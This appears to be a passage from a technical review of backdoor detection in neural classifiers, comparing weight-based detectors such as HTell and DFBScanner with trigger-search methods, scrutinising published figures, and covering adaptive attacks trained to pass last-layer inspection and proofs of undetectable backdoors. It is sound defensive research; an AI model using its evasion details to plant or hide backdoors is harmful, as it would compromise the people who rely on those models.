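$$r_k^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,k}, \qquad r_k^{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,k}^2} .$$

HTell uses the mean for most architectures and the norm for PreactResNet18. If the highest value over all classes exceeds a threshold, it flags the network and identifies the class with that value as the target.

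The norm gives more weight to a few strong responses than the mean does. Suppose one class gets a probability of 0.3 from each of four random vectors, and another gets 1.0, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Both have a mean of 0.3, but their norms are 0.6 and 1.01.

For a head with a single linear layer, we can work out what the random vectors measure. If the $D$ features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the score of class $k$ has

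$$\text{average} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj} + b_k, \qquad \text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{12}\lVert w_k \rVert^2 .$$

A class's average score therefore depends on its bias and on the row mean that Fields and colleagues tested. With 512 features, raising a row's mean by 0.02 raises its average score by 5.12, enough to multiply the class's odds against any other class by 167. The row's norm determines how widely the score varies, and the angles between rows determine how the scores vary together. A single statistic thus combines several of the properties that DFBScanner collects as separate indicators. In this simple case, the last layer's weights determine everything HTell measures, even though HTell runs the layer to measure it.

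The row mean drops out of the average score when the vectors are normally distributed, leaving only the bias. This may explain why HTell works on PreactResNet18. The mean-only test found none of the patch backdoors in that architecture, while HTell found 31 of 32 on CIFAR-10 and 38 of 40 on GTSRB.

HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11%). It took an average of 12.69 ms per network on a graphics card, and 83 ms per network for the smaller collection on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. CIFAR-10 was the hardest dataset for both HTell and DFBScanner, but HTell found 97.43% of the backdoored networks there.

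These results depend on calibration. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the distribution, statistic and threshold for each architecture. Choosing the wrong distribution makes the detector much worse:

| Architecture | Uniform: found | False alarms | Normal: found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 99.1% | 1.1% | 81.3% | 8.2% |
| VGG16 | 98.7% | 0% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
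| EfficientNet | 62.5% | 10.0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| PreactResNet18 | 57.1% | 9.1% | 98.1% | 1.1% |

The first step usually identifies the right distribution from random noise alone, but setting the threshold still requires comparable networks. The researchers concede that this is difficult for a new architecture.

For all-to-all attacks, which have no single target, a version of the detector compares the whole list of class statistics with the average list for clean networks, much as DFBScanner does. It found 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, with eight false alarms on 210 clean networks. On clean-label attacks, it found 86 of 88, with three false alarms on 30 clean networks. It can't identify the target class in either case.

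### What each detector needs

The table compares the two families, with times for one CIFAR-10 network. The time for ABS comes from Wang, Xiang and colleagues, the time for DFBScanner from Yu and colleagues, and the other times from Yu, Yin and colleagues. The row-mean test and DFBScanner ran on an ordinary processor, and the rest all ran on the same model of graphics card. A dash means no comparable time is available or the method judges images instead of networks.

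| Detector | Needs images | Needs gradients | Needs a reference collection | Names the target class | Recovers the trigger | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | the training set | no | no | yes | finds poisoned images | – |
| STRIP | clean images | no | no | from a caught image | catches triggered images | – |
| Neural Cleanse | clean images | yes | no | yes | yes | 377 s |
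| ABS | clean images | yes | no | yes | yes | 50 s |
| Litmus patterns | no | only to build them | yes | no | no | – |
| FreeEagle | no | yes | for its threshold | yes | no | 66 s |
| MM-BD | no | yes | no | yes | no | 16 s |
| BARBIE | no | yes | yes | no | no | 177 s |
| HTell | no | no | for its settings | yes | no | 8.5 ms |
| Row-mean test | no | no | no | yes | no | 0.2 ms |
| DFBScanner | no | no | yes | yes | no | 1.1 ms |
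| Linear classifier on weights | no | no | yes | no | no | – |

The difference in speed grows with the number of classes because the gradient-based methods repeat their search for each class. On the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, HTell took 15 ms per network, MM-BD about 30 minutes, BARBIE more than five hours and Neural Cleanse over a day. These times exclude the work of building a reference collection. A platform can spread that work over thousands of similar networks, but a buyer checking one unusual network can't. MM-BD needs neither images nor other networks, so it may suit that buyer better if it remains accurate.

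### The shared comparison

Yu, Yin and colleagues ran seven rival detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. Besides the methods above, they included FeatureRE, which reconstructs triggers in the space of feature vectors, and DF-TND, which tests how easily small changes push images into each class. Each cell gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, in per cent:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet | Printed total |
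|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100 / 0 | 52.8 / 18.2 | 54.2 / 12.8 | 61.1 / 15.9 | 47.2 / 15.1 |
| FeatureRE | 75.0 / 0 | 27.6 / 11.7 | 38.9 / 12.1 | 69.3 / 15.9 | 44.0 / 11.6 |
| DF-TND | 40.0 / 50.0 | 20.0 / 4.5 | 7.1 / 9.0 | 0.7 / 2.3 | 7.3 / 9.1 |
| FreeEagle | 35.0 / 10.0 | 25.7 / 16.9 | 43.8 / 12.1 | 15.7 / 6.8 | 35.0 / 12.5 |
| MM-BD | 60.0 / 22.7 | 31.9 / 26.0 | 40.4 / 15.4 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 35.1 / 19.4 |
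| BARBIE | 95.0 / 15.0 | 86.2 / 62.3 | 86.7 / 61.5 | 92.1 / 68.2 | 87.9 / 59.1 |
| Row-mean test | 15.0 / 45.0 | 52.4 / 7.6 | 65.2 / 22.0 | 42.5 / 4.6 | 57.8 / 15.5 |
| HTell | 100 / 0 | 98.1 / 3.9 | 99.1 / 1.1 | 99.3 / 0 | 99.0 / 1.7 |

The DFBScanner paper by Yu and colleagues contains nearly the same comparison, for 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet | Printed total |
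|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100 / 0 | 52.8 / 18.2 | 54.2 / 12.8 | 69.6 / 15.9 | 45.3 / 13.8 |
| FeatureRE | 75.0 / 0 | 26.7 / 13.6 | 37.1 / 14.1 | 69.3 / 15.9 | 43.7 / 12.9 |
| DF-TND | 40.0 / 50.0 | 20.0 / 4.5 | 20.8 / 9.0 | 26.8 / 2.3 | 22.4 / 10.5 |
| FreeEagle | 35.0 / 13.6 | 26.7 / 18.2 | 46.1 / 10.3 | 24.3 / 6.8 | 37.9 / 12.4 |
| MM-BD | 60.0 / 22.7 | 33.3 / 28.8 | 41.1 / 18.0 | 34.3 / 15.9 | 38.7 / 21.4 |
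| BARBIE | 95.0 / 15.0 | 86.2 / 62.3 | 86.7 / 61.5 | 92.1 / 68.2 | 87.9 / 59.1 |
| Row-mean test | 15.0 / 45.5 | 56.7 / 7.6 | 75.7 / 9.0 | 42.5 / 4.6 | 64.1 / 11.4 |
| DFBScanner | 100 / 0 | 88.3 / 1.5 | 99.0 / 0 | 97.9 / 2.3 | 97.2 / 1.0 |

At face value, the tables show two calibrated last-layer detectors performing far better than every method that optimises inputs. Neural Cleanse finds all the backdoored MNIST networks but only about half of those on CIFAR-10. This is plausible because the MNIST networks contain only BadNets patches, while the other datasets include warps, faint patterns and triggers that change with the image, which a search for a small patch was not designed to find. BARBIE finds 88% of the backdoored networks but also flags 59% of the clean ones, so a positive result gives a buyer little evidence of a backdoor.

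The two papers share six of their seven authors and each tests the team's own method, so the second table is not an independent replication of the first. The researchers did try to be fair by using the competing methods' official code and tuning those methods' thresholds for each pairing of dataset and architecture.

The printed totals for Neural Cleanse also don't match its results on the four datasets. Weighting each dataset by its number of backdoored networks gives about 56% in the first table and 58% in the second, instead of 47.2% and 45.3%. This matters for the comparison between families because the correction reduces the row-mean test's lead over Neural Cleanse in the first table from more than ten points to less than two.

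BARBIE's results are identical in both tables, although the test collections differ. The second table apparently reuses results from the first collection, because a false-positive rate of 15% on MNIST is possible with the first collection's 20 clean networks (three of them) but not with the second's 22. Some of Neural Cleanse's figures in the first table seem to come from the second collection. Its 52.78% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 95 of the second collection's 180 networks, and no whole number out of the first collection's 210 gives the same percentage.

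The TinyImageNet detection rates are also odd because they differ between the two tables, even though both collections have 280 backdoored and 44 clean networks and the false-positive rates match. MM-BD detects 34.3% of the backdoored networks in one table and 20.0% in the other, and DF-TND falls from 26.8% to 0.7%. The HTell paper may count a detection only if the detector also identifies the correct target class, as its remark about BARBIE suggests, but it does not discuss the change.

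Both papers report saving time on the two datasets with many classes by estimating only the "putative target class" for Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND. If this means a single search per network, the outlier test in Neural Cleanse had no other classes for comparison, and neither paper explains what replaced it.

None of this changes the large gap between HTell or DFBScanner and the rest, but the exact scores of the rivals deserve little trust.

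### MM-BD in its designers' hands

Wang, Xiang and colleagues report much better results for MM-BD. They trained 30 clean ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, and 30 backdoored ones for each of ten attacks. Some triggers worked on a single source class and others on all classes but the target. A detection counted only if the detector also named the right target:

| CIFAR-10 networks | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MM-BD |
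|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 43.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Faint chessboard, one source class | 66.7% | 26.7% | 86.7% |
| Faint chessboard, all source classes | 100% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| One changed pixel, one source class | 56.7% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| One changed pixel, all source classes | 36.7% | 80.0% | 100% |
| BadNets patch, one source class | 93.3% | 46.7% | 90.0% |
| BadNets patch, all source classes | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
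| One-colour patch, one source class | 90.0% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| One-colour patch, all source classes | 76.7% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Blended noise patch, one source class | 36.7% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended noise patch, all source classes | 33.3% | 90.0% | 100% |

Each row covers 30 networks, so a rate of 86.7% means 26 networks and has a standard error of about six percentage points. The ±34.0 beside it in the paper is the spread of individual outcomes, not the uncertainty of the rate. Among clean networks on the other datasets, MM-BD flagged none of 30 on CIFAR-100, none of ten on TinyImageNet and three of 30 on GTSRB.

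These results support part of the shared comparison. Neural Cleanse again detects BadNets patches well and several other triggers poorly, and its false-alarm rate is even higher. It may have been at a disadvantage here because it had only ten images per class, while its designers used the training set.

The two teams got very different results with MM-BD. Both tested it on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with patch backdoors that worked on every source class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues detected all 60 such networks, while Yu, Yin and colleagues detected 8 of 32. Yu and colleagues suggest that MM-BD's designers tested too few architectures, but that can't explain a difference within one architecture. They also point out that different patches change the margins by different amounts, which might explain some of the gap.

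The poisoning rate does not explain the disagreement. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that more poisoned images should make the target class's margin stand out more, and they showed this in a small example with two-dimensional inputs. But when Yu, Yin and colleagues tested MM-BD on ResNet18, it found 5 of 16 backdoored networks at a poisoning rate of 1%, 4 at 5% and only 1 at 10%. Either the margin depends heavily on training details that neither team has isolated, or one of the teams did not run the method as intended.

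MM-BD also did well on more elaborate attacks in its designers' tests, finding 10 of 10 networks with warped triggers and 8 of 10 with a different trigger for each image. For clean-label attacks, its success rose with that of the attack:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Networks MM-BD found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

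The missed network may therefore be one whose backdoor hardly works, though an attacker might be content with a success rate of 65%.

Other comparisons of the two families also give mixed results. Joint decompositions of the weights beat several trigger searches in Hossain and Oates's tests, but a trigger search easily beat the linear weight classifier in Round 13 of TrojAI.

### What images add

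A weight-based detector gives a score and sometimes a target class. Neural Cleanse also gives a pattern that the buyer can paste onto her own pictures to see whether the network misclassifies them. In the six networks of Wang, Yao and colleagues, the recovered triggers all had success rates above 97.5%. They were often smaller than the originals:

| Network | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered trigger |
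|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 |
| TrojanNN, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| TrojanNN, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Sizes are sums of mask values. For the four BadNets networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. For the two TrojanNN networks, it was in a different place and looked different, so the search had found another pattern that activated the same backdoor.

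A working pattern does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues note that some clean networks have "intrinsic" backdoors, which arise when the images of a class share very uniform features, and that no general method can yet rule these out. The pattern still shows the buyer a concrete weakness, whereas a high score from a weight-based detector gives her nothing to test.

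The recovered trigger also helps repair the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues pasted it onto a fifth of a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on the set for one pass. This lowered the success rate of the attacker's own trigger to at most 6.7%. After the same training without the trigger, the four BadNets backdoors still had success rates above 93%. Repair is also possible without images. Zheng and colleagues removed most backdoors by deleting channels based on their weights alone.

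A buyer who uses a recovered trigger to repair a network can be misled if she tests the repair with that same trigger. In the TrojanNN network with the square trigger, switching off the 30% of units that responded most to the recovered trigger cut that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

A fast detector such as HTell or DFBScanner could shorten such a search by flagging a suspected class. Neural Cleanse could then search only that class and perhaps 20 random ones for comparison. At the 14.6 seconds per class measured on the YouTube network, this would take about five minutes instead of 5.2 hours. None of these papers tests the combination, and it would fail whenever the fast detector flagged the wrong class.

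Analyzing a network's weights cannot reveal whether a particular incoming picture carries a trigger. STRIP is built to detect such pictures, and Neural Cleanse can also do so with a filter. The filter uses the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the recovered trigger, and rejects pictures that produce a high average activation in them. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered pictures in the four BadNets networks. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two TrojanNN networks, where the recovered trigger differed from the real one.

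## When does weight inspection give the wrong answer?

A website that hosts thousands of networks could run DFBScanner, which combines several scores from the last layer, on every upload. The check takes about a millisecond, and it caught 97% of the backdoored networks in its designers' tests. But nearly all the networks on such a site are probably clean, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

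### False alarms in a large repository

Suppose the site hosts 10,000 networks and 100 of them have backdoors. Yu and colleagues report two pairs of error rates for DFBScanner. Both pairs belong to the same version of the detector, but one comes from the smaller test collection, with 210 clean networks, and the other from the full collection, with 382. On the site, one would expect:

| | Rates from the smaller collection | Rates from the full collection |
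|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 97.17% | 97.22% |
| False-positive rate | 0.95% | 4.19% |
| Backdoored networks flagged, of 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Clean networks flagged, of 9,900 | 94 | 415 |
| Share of flagged networks with a backdoor | 51% | 19% |

Before the check, the odds that a network has a backdoor are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 102 for the smaller collection, so a flagged network is about as likely to have a backdoor as not. The ratio is 23 for the full collection, so the odds are still more than 4 to 1 that a flagged network is clean.

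A network that passes has about a 0.03% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1% before inspection. This estimate holds only if the backdoors on the site resemble those in the tests.

With two false alarms among 210 networks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.12% to 3.4%. The share of flagged networks on the site that have backdoors would be 89% at the lowest rate and 22% at the highest. The full collection had 16 false alarms among 382 networks, which gives an interval of about 2.4% to 6.7%, so between 13% and 29% of flagged networks would have backdoors.

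The two false-alarm counts are also hard to reconcile. The smaller collection is a random selection from the full one, so the other 14 false alarms must have come from the 172 clean networks outside it, a rate of 8.1%. If the detector and its thresholds were the same in both tests, a split this uneven would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand selections. Yu and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

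The estimate from the full collection is also an average over very different datasets. At the full-collection rates for each dataset, 11% of the flags would be correct if the site hosted only CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 60% if it hosted only GTSRB classifiers. HTell, which feeds random vectors into the last layer, had a true-positive rate of 99.03% and a false-positive rate of 2.11% over all its datasets, so 32% of its flags would be correct.

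A detector that finds 97% of the backdoors would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. Its designers would have to test about 2,750 clean networks without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, but the full collection has only 382.

To deal with false alarms, Reese and colleagues suggest using the weights for a first pass, then trying to reconstruct a trigger for each flagged network. At the 377 seconds per CIFAR-10 network reported earlier, Neural Cleanse would need 44 days for all 10,000 networks but 54 hours for the 512 that DFBScanner would flag. However, Neural Cleanse found only about half of the CIFAR-10 backdoors in the shared comparison, so failing to reconstruct a trigger would not show that a flagged network is clean.

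### What the threshold depends on

DFBScanner has a separate threshold for each pairing of architecture and dataset. It was calibrated with 160 clean networks across 18 pairings, or about nine per pairing if divided evenly. If a threshold sat exactly at the most extreme of nine clean scores, a tenth clean network would have a one-in-ten chance of falling beyond it, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the most extreme. That chance can be lower where backdoored networks score far from clean ones, because the threshold can then be set some distance from the clean scores.

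Yu and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on the calibration collection of 864 backdoored networks and 160 clean ones. The F1 score counts a false alarm and a missed backdoor about equally. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds 1.6 false alarms in the collection but 99 on the imagined site, so a threshold that suits the collection is too lenient for the site. HTell's designers maximised the true-positive rate while keeping the false-positive rate below 5%. At a 5% false-positive rate, no more than 17% of the flags on the site could be correct.

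The choice of backdoored networks for calibration matters too. Yu and colleagues repeated the calibration with three other sets. The totals below combine their results for the four datasets, and the last column applies them to the site:

| Backdoored networks per attack, architecture and dataset | True-positive rate | Clean networks flagged, of 382 | Correct flags on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with fixed target classes (original) | 97.2% | 16 | 19% |
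| One, with a random target class | 97.5% | 10 | 27% |
| Three, with random target classes | 98.1% | 12 | 24% |
| Three, from a random half of the attacks | 96.6% | 11 | 25% |

The true-positive rate hardly moves, while the number of false alarms varies by more than a third.

Clean networks also differ from one another because of chance in training. The test collection has up to 25 clean networks for a single architecture and dataset, trained from scratch with different random seeds. BARBIE flags scores outside a range seen in clean networks. Yu and colleagues and Yu, Yin and colleagues both suspect that chance variation is why it flagged 59% of the clean networks in their comparison. Neither team tested this explanation, for example by training the clean networks from one seed.

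The row-mean test has the same difficulty. Reese and colleagues write that the natural variation in last-layer weights depends on the architecture and dataset, and that a large collection of clean and backdoored networks helps set the threshold. A buyer who follows this advice loses the test's main advantage, which is that it requires only the model file.

A threshold chosen for one task can also fail completely on another. HTell usually scores a network by the highest average probability that any class receives across the random vectors. In one experiment, Yu, Yin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.179 for classifiers of house-number digits (ten classes) and 0.081 for classifiers of traffic signs (43 classes). The average probabilities of all classes add up to one, so with ten classes the highest is at least 0.1. The traffic-sign threshold would therefore flag every digit classifier, including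 clean ones.

Changes made to a network after training can also mislead weight inspection. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning (removing weights) or quantisation (storing them with fewer bits) can produce patterns that look like a backdoor or obscure a real one. When Yu, Yin and colleagues tested HTell on 8-bit networks, they recalibrated it with ten clean and five backdoored 8-bit networks.

### Ranking networks without a trusted collection

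Someone who audits a public site may have plenty of comparable networks without knowing which ones are clean. Yu, Yin and colleagues tested whether HTell could still rank the networks usefully. They mixed 100 clean networks with between 10 and 100 backdoored ones, ranked them from highest score to lowest, and computed the average precision. Each backdoored network in the ranking has a precision, which is the share of networks from the top of the list through that one that have backdoors. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If a list has three backdoored networks, ranked first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92.

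With ten backdoored networks in the mixture, the average precision on CIFAR-10 was 91% for ResNet18, 95% for EfficientNet-B3 and 100% for GoogleNet and SqueezeNet. On GTSRB it was at least 99.5% for every architecture tested and every mixture. The experiment did not include PreactResNet18, VGG16 or CNN6.

These are good rankings, but the auditor still has to decide where to stop reading the list. The mixtures also contained a much larger share of backdoored networks than a real site probably would. Suppose the top 11 networks on the list are ten backdoored ones and one clean one. With ten times as many clean networks, the auditor would expect about ten of them to score that high, and only half of the top 20 would have backdoors.

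DFBScanner's test on mixed collections compared the networks with one another, so it relied on most of them being clean. HTell scores each network separately, and its ranking still worked when half the networks had backdoors.

### How the attack changes the result

The main results for both detectors come from networks with a poisoning rate of 10%. To see what happens at lower rates, Yu, Yin and colleagues trained ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 with eight patches and two target classes. This gave 16 backdoored networks for each architecture and poisoning rate, and they added 20 clean networks per architecture:

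| Detector and architecture | Found at 1% | Found at 5% | Found at 10% | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only test, ResNet18 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 2 of 20 |
| Mean-only test, ResNet34 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 20 |
| Mean-only test, ResNet50 | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 3 of 20 |
| HTell, ResNet18 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| HTell, ResNet34 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 1 of 20 |
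| HTell, ResNet50 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 20 |

The mean-only test probably does find fewer backdoors when fewer images are poisoned. The gap between 10 and 14 networks for ResNet50 could be chance, but the test found fewer backdoors at 1% poisoning than at 10% in all three architectures, with totals of 32 and 43 out of 48. This agrees with the derivation by Fields and colleagues, because fewer poisoned images add fewer feature vectors from other classes to the target row. HTell's total also fell, from 48 at 10% to 43 at 1%.

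One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is still 500 images. Chen and colleagues' attack worked at a poisoning rate of less than one in ten thousand, and none of these tests used a rate nearly that low.

Other attacks violate the assumptions of the mean-only test more directly. The next table gives the results of Yu, Yin and colleagues for five of them. For the all-to-all and clean-label attacks, the researchers adapted both detectors to compare whole lists of class scores, as DFBScanner does:

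| Attack | Mean-only: found | Mean-only: false alarms | HTell: found | HTell: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-patch | 43 of 44 | 2 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| LOTUS (split trigger) | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| All-to-all | 550 of 700 | 66 of 210 | 693 of 700 | 8 of 210 |
| Clean-label | 59 of 88 | 8 of 30 | 86 of 88 | 3 of 30 |
| Backdoored feature layers | 3 of 120 | 0 of 60 | 119 of 120 | 0 of 60 |

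LOTUS divides the images it attacks into groups and uses a different trigger for each group. Yu, Yin and colleagues say the mean-only test failed because multiple triggers shift the feature vector in complicated ways. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the derivation for the row mean does not require a single trigger. It would still predict a higher mean if the relabelled images came from every class, but the researchers do not report which classes they came from. They also used different architectures for LOTUS and Adaptive-patch, so the attack may not explain the whole difference between 6 and 43 networks.

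For the all-to-all attacks, detection rates again differed widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The adapted mean-only test found 2 of 50 backdoored VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and 46 of 50 on GTSRB. HTell's seven misses were all on CIFAR-10, and five of them were in PreactResNet18.

The clean-label row combines four attacks on ResNet18, including SIG, whose trigger is a pattern of regular waves, and Narcissus, which computes its trigger using a separate trained network. Clean-label attacks add no feature vectors from other classes to the target row, so the argument for a higher mean does not apply. The adapted mean-only test detected 21 of 22 Narcissus networks but only 12 of 22 SIG networks. HTell did much better, but at its false-alarm rate in this test, only about 9% of its flags on the imagined site would be correct.

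In the last row, the attacker supplies only the layers that compute the feature vector. The buyer trains new final layers on her own pictures, and the resulting classifier inherits the backdoor. Yu, Yin and colleagues built such feature layers from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, then added final layers for house numbers or traffic signs. The buyer's pictures presumably contain no triggers, so training on them doesn't raise the target row as Fields and colleagues described. The mean-only test missed 117 of these 120 backdoors.

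HTell's results in these tests may be better than a buyer could expect. The researchers trained extra networks to calibrate the detector for several of the attacks, including the all-to-all and clean-label ones, so they knew which kind of attack to look for. A buyer who does not know the kind of attack would have to run both the usual version and the one that compares whole lists. The two versions had false-positive rates of 2.1% on the main collection and 3.8% in the all-to-all test, respectively. If the false alarms fell on different networks, the combined rate would be 5.9%.

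Nearly all the backdoors in these collections also work very reliably. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may accept a lower attack success rate if the trigger will reach the system many times. Such a backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave a weaker trace. Their experiments on this question used language models.

### Does spare capacity hide a backdoor?

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* discusses a conjecture that could explain some of the missed backdoors. A network with far more weights than its task requires might store the backdoor in the spare ones, with little visible change elsewhere. Without spare weights, the backdoor would have to alter weights that the normal task uses, which should be easier for an inspector to see.

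Huster and colleagues found some support for this in language models. Round 9 of TrojAI had three tasks and three architectures, so they had to train their linear detector separately for each of the nine combinations. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector worked better on the simpler architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. This is weak evidence because the architectures differ in more than capacity and each combination had only about 70 test networks.

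The same team's results on image classifiers are mixed. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, their unsorted detector did much better on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 than on those trained on CIFAR-10. This fits the conjecture, since distinguishing 100 classes should leave less spare capacity in the same architecture than distinguishing ten. But sorting the weights removed the difference, so the backdoor was detectable in the CIFAR-10 networks too. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the sorted detector needed equally few training networks for both architectures, although Huster and colleagues describe the convolutional one as having higher capacity.

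The experiment with three sizes of ResNet is a more direct test, because the task and the attacks stay the same while the network grows. Over the three poisoning rates, the detectors found:

| Detector | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only test | 37 of 48 | 42 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| HTell | 45 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| BARBIE | 44 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

Neither last-layer test gets steadily worse as networks get larger, even though ResNet50 has about twice as many weights as ResNet18. BARBIE does get steadily worse, but Yu, Yin and colleagues ran it for the same number of optimisation steps on every size of network and suggest that it needs more for larger ones.

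DFBScanner did much better on CNN6 networks for GTSRB than on those for CIFAR-10, possibly because GTSRB's 43 classes use more of the network's capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. Yu and colleagues offer a different explanation that also fits the results. They think that having few classes limits what the last layer can hold, while having many lets training plant the backdoor through local changes to the weights.

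Reese and colleagues conclude from the whole TrojAI programme that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. They also argue that larger networks give attackers more space, so detectors need finer features and more reference networks. Both the tasks and the network sizes changed during the programme, so its results don't isolate the effect of spare capacity.

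One group in the programme tried to measure unused capacity itself. For each input, the researchers record which units of a layer have a positive output. A layer with three units has eight possible patterns. If there are two classes, an ideal layer would reserve four patterns for each class and use them equally often, so each pattern would have a share of $p_i = 1/4$ within its class. With $q_i$ as the actual shares for one class, the inefficiency is

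$$D = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

A class that always produces the same pattern has an inefficiency of 2. One that uses two patterns equally often has an inefficiency of 1, and one that uses all four equally often has an inefficiency of 0. The researchers hypothesize that a backdoor lowers this number because the network needs additional patterns for the trigger. Their toy networks have a few units per layer and classify points in a plane. The measurement requires input data and a clean version of the network for comparison, so a buyer who has only the model file could not use it.

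### Attackers who expect inspection

All the results so far concern attackers who ignore the detector, or who try to evade detection in general. Both teams also tested attackers who know how last-layer inspection works and train the network to pass it. They used two such attacks, here called A and B:

| Detector | Attack A, CIFAR-10 | Attack A, GTSRB | Attack B, CIFAR-10 | Attack B, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
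| DFBScanner | 65.0% | 56.7% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| HTell | 53.6% | 38.6% | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| HTell, one layer earlier | 78.6% | 69.3% | 92.1% | 89.3% |

Under attack B, HTell finds only 5% to 11% of the backdoored networks. If every backdoor on the imagined site were of this kind, passing the check would barely lower a network's 1% chance of having a backdoor.

Feeding the random vectors in one layer earlier restored HTell's detection rate for attack B to about 90%. Yu, Yin and colleagues kept the original settings for this test and expect better results after recalibration. But they do not report how many clean networks HTell flags after this change, so the improvement is hard to judge. A detector that flags most clean networks, as BARBIE did, can also find most backdoors. An attacker who knew about the change could presumably prepare for it too.

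The teams measured different effects of attack B on performance. In the DFBScanner experiments, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points and the attack success rate by 9.4 points. In the HTell experiments, clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points and the attack success rate rose slightly. A buyer would not notice either drop in clean accuracy, because they have no comparable clean network to measure it against.

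### What theory rules out and what it allows

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain problems from cryptography and statistics have no efficient solution.

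*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, in which the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input and does not have to decide in advance whether the network has a backdoor.

Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ with two possible outputs, from a known class, and a distribution of inputs. One input $x^*$ is then drawn at random from this distribution to be the trigger. The attacker must find another function $f^*$ in the same class that gives the opposite output on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives $x^*$ and either $f$ or $f^*$, each with probability one half, and must decide which function she has. She may draw more inputs from the distribution.

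Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, she could pick an input on which two equally ordinary functions disagree, and the defender would have no basis for calling either answer wrong.

One defence is to train a replacement. The defender draws $m$ inputs, labels them with the function she received, and trains a new function $h$ on them. She raises the alarm if $h$ and the received function disagree on $x^*$. Suppose $m$ is 10,000, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and $h$ normally errs on 2% of inputs. The chance that $f$ and $f^*$ differ on any of the 10,000 inputs is at most 1%. Otherwise the labels all match $f$, so $h$ learns to imitate $f$ and disagrees with it on $x^*$ only about 2% of the time. The defender therefore misses the trigger at most 3% of the time, and raises a false alarm on an ordinary input about 2% of the time.

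If a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, an efficient defence exists for it, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For a defender with unlimited computing power, defence is possible roughly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination).

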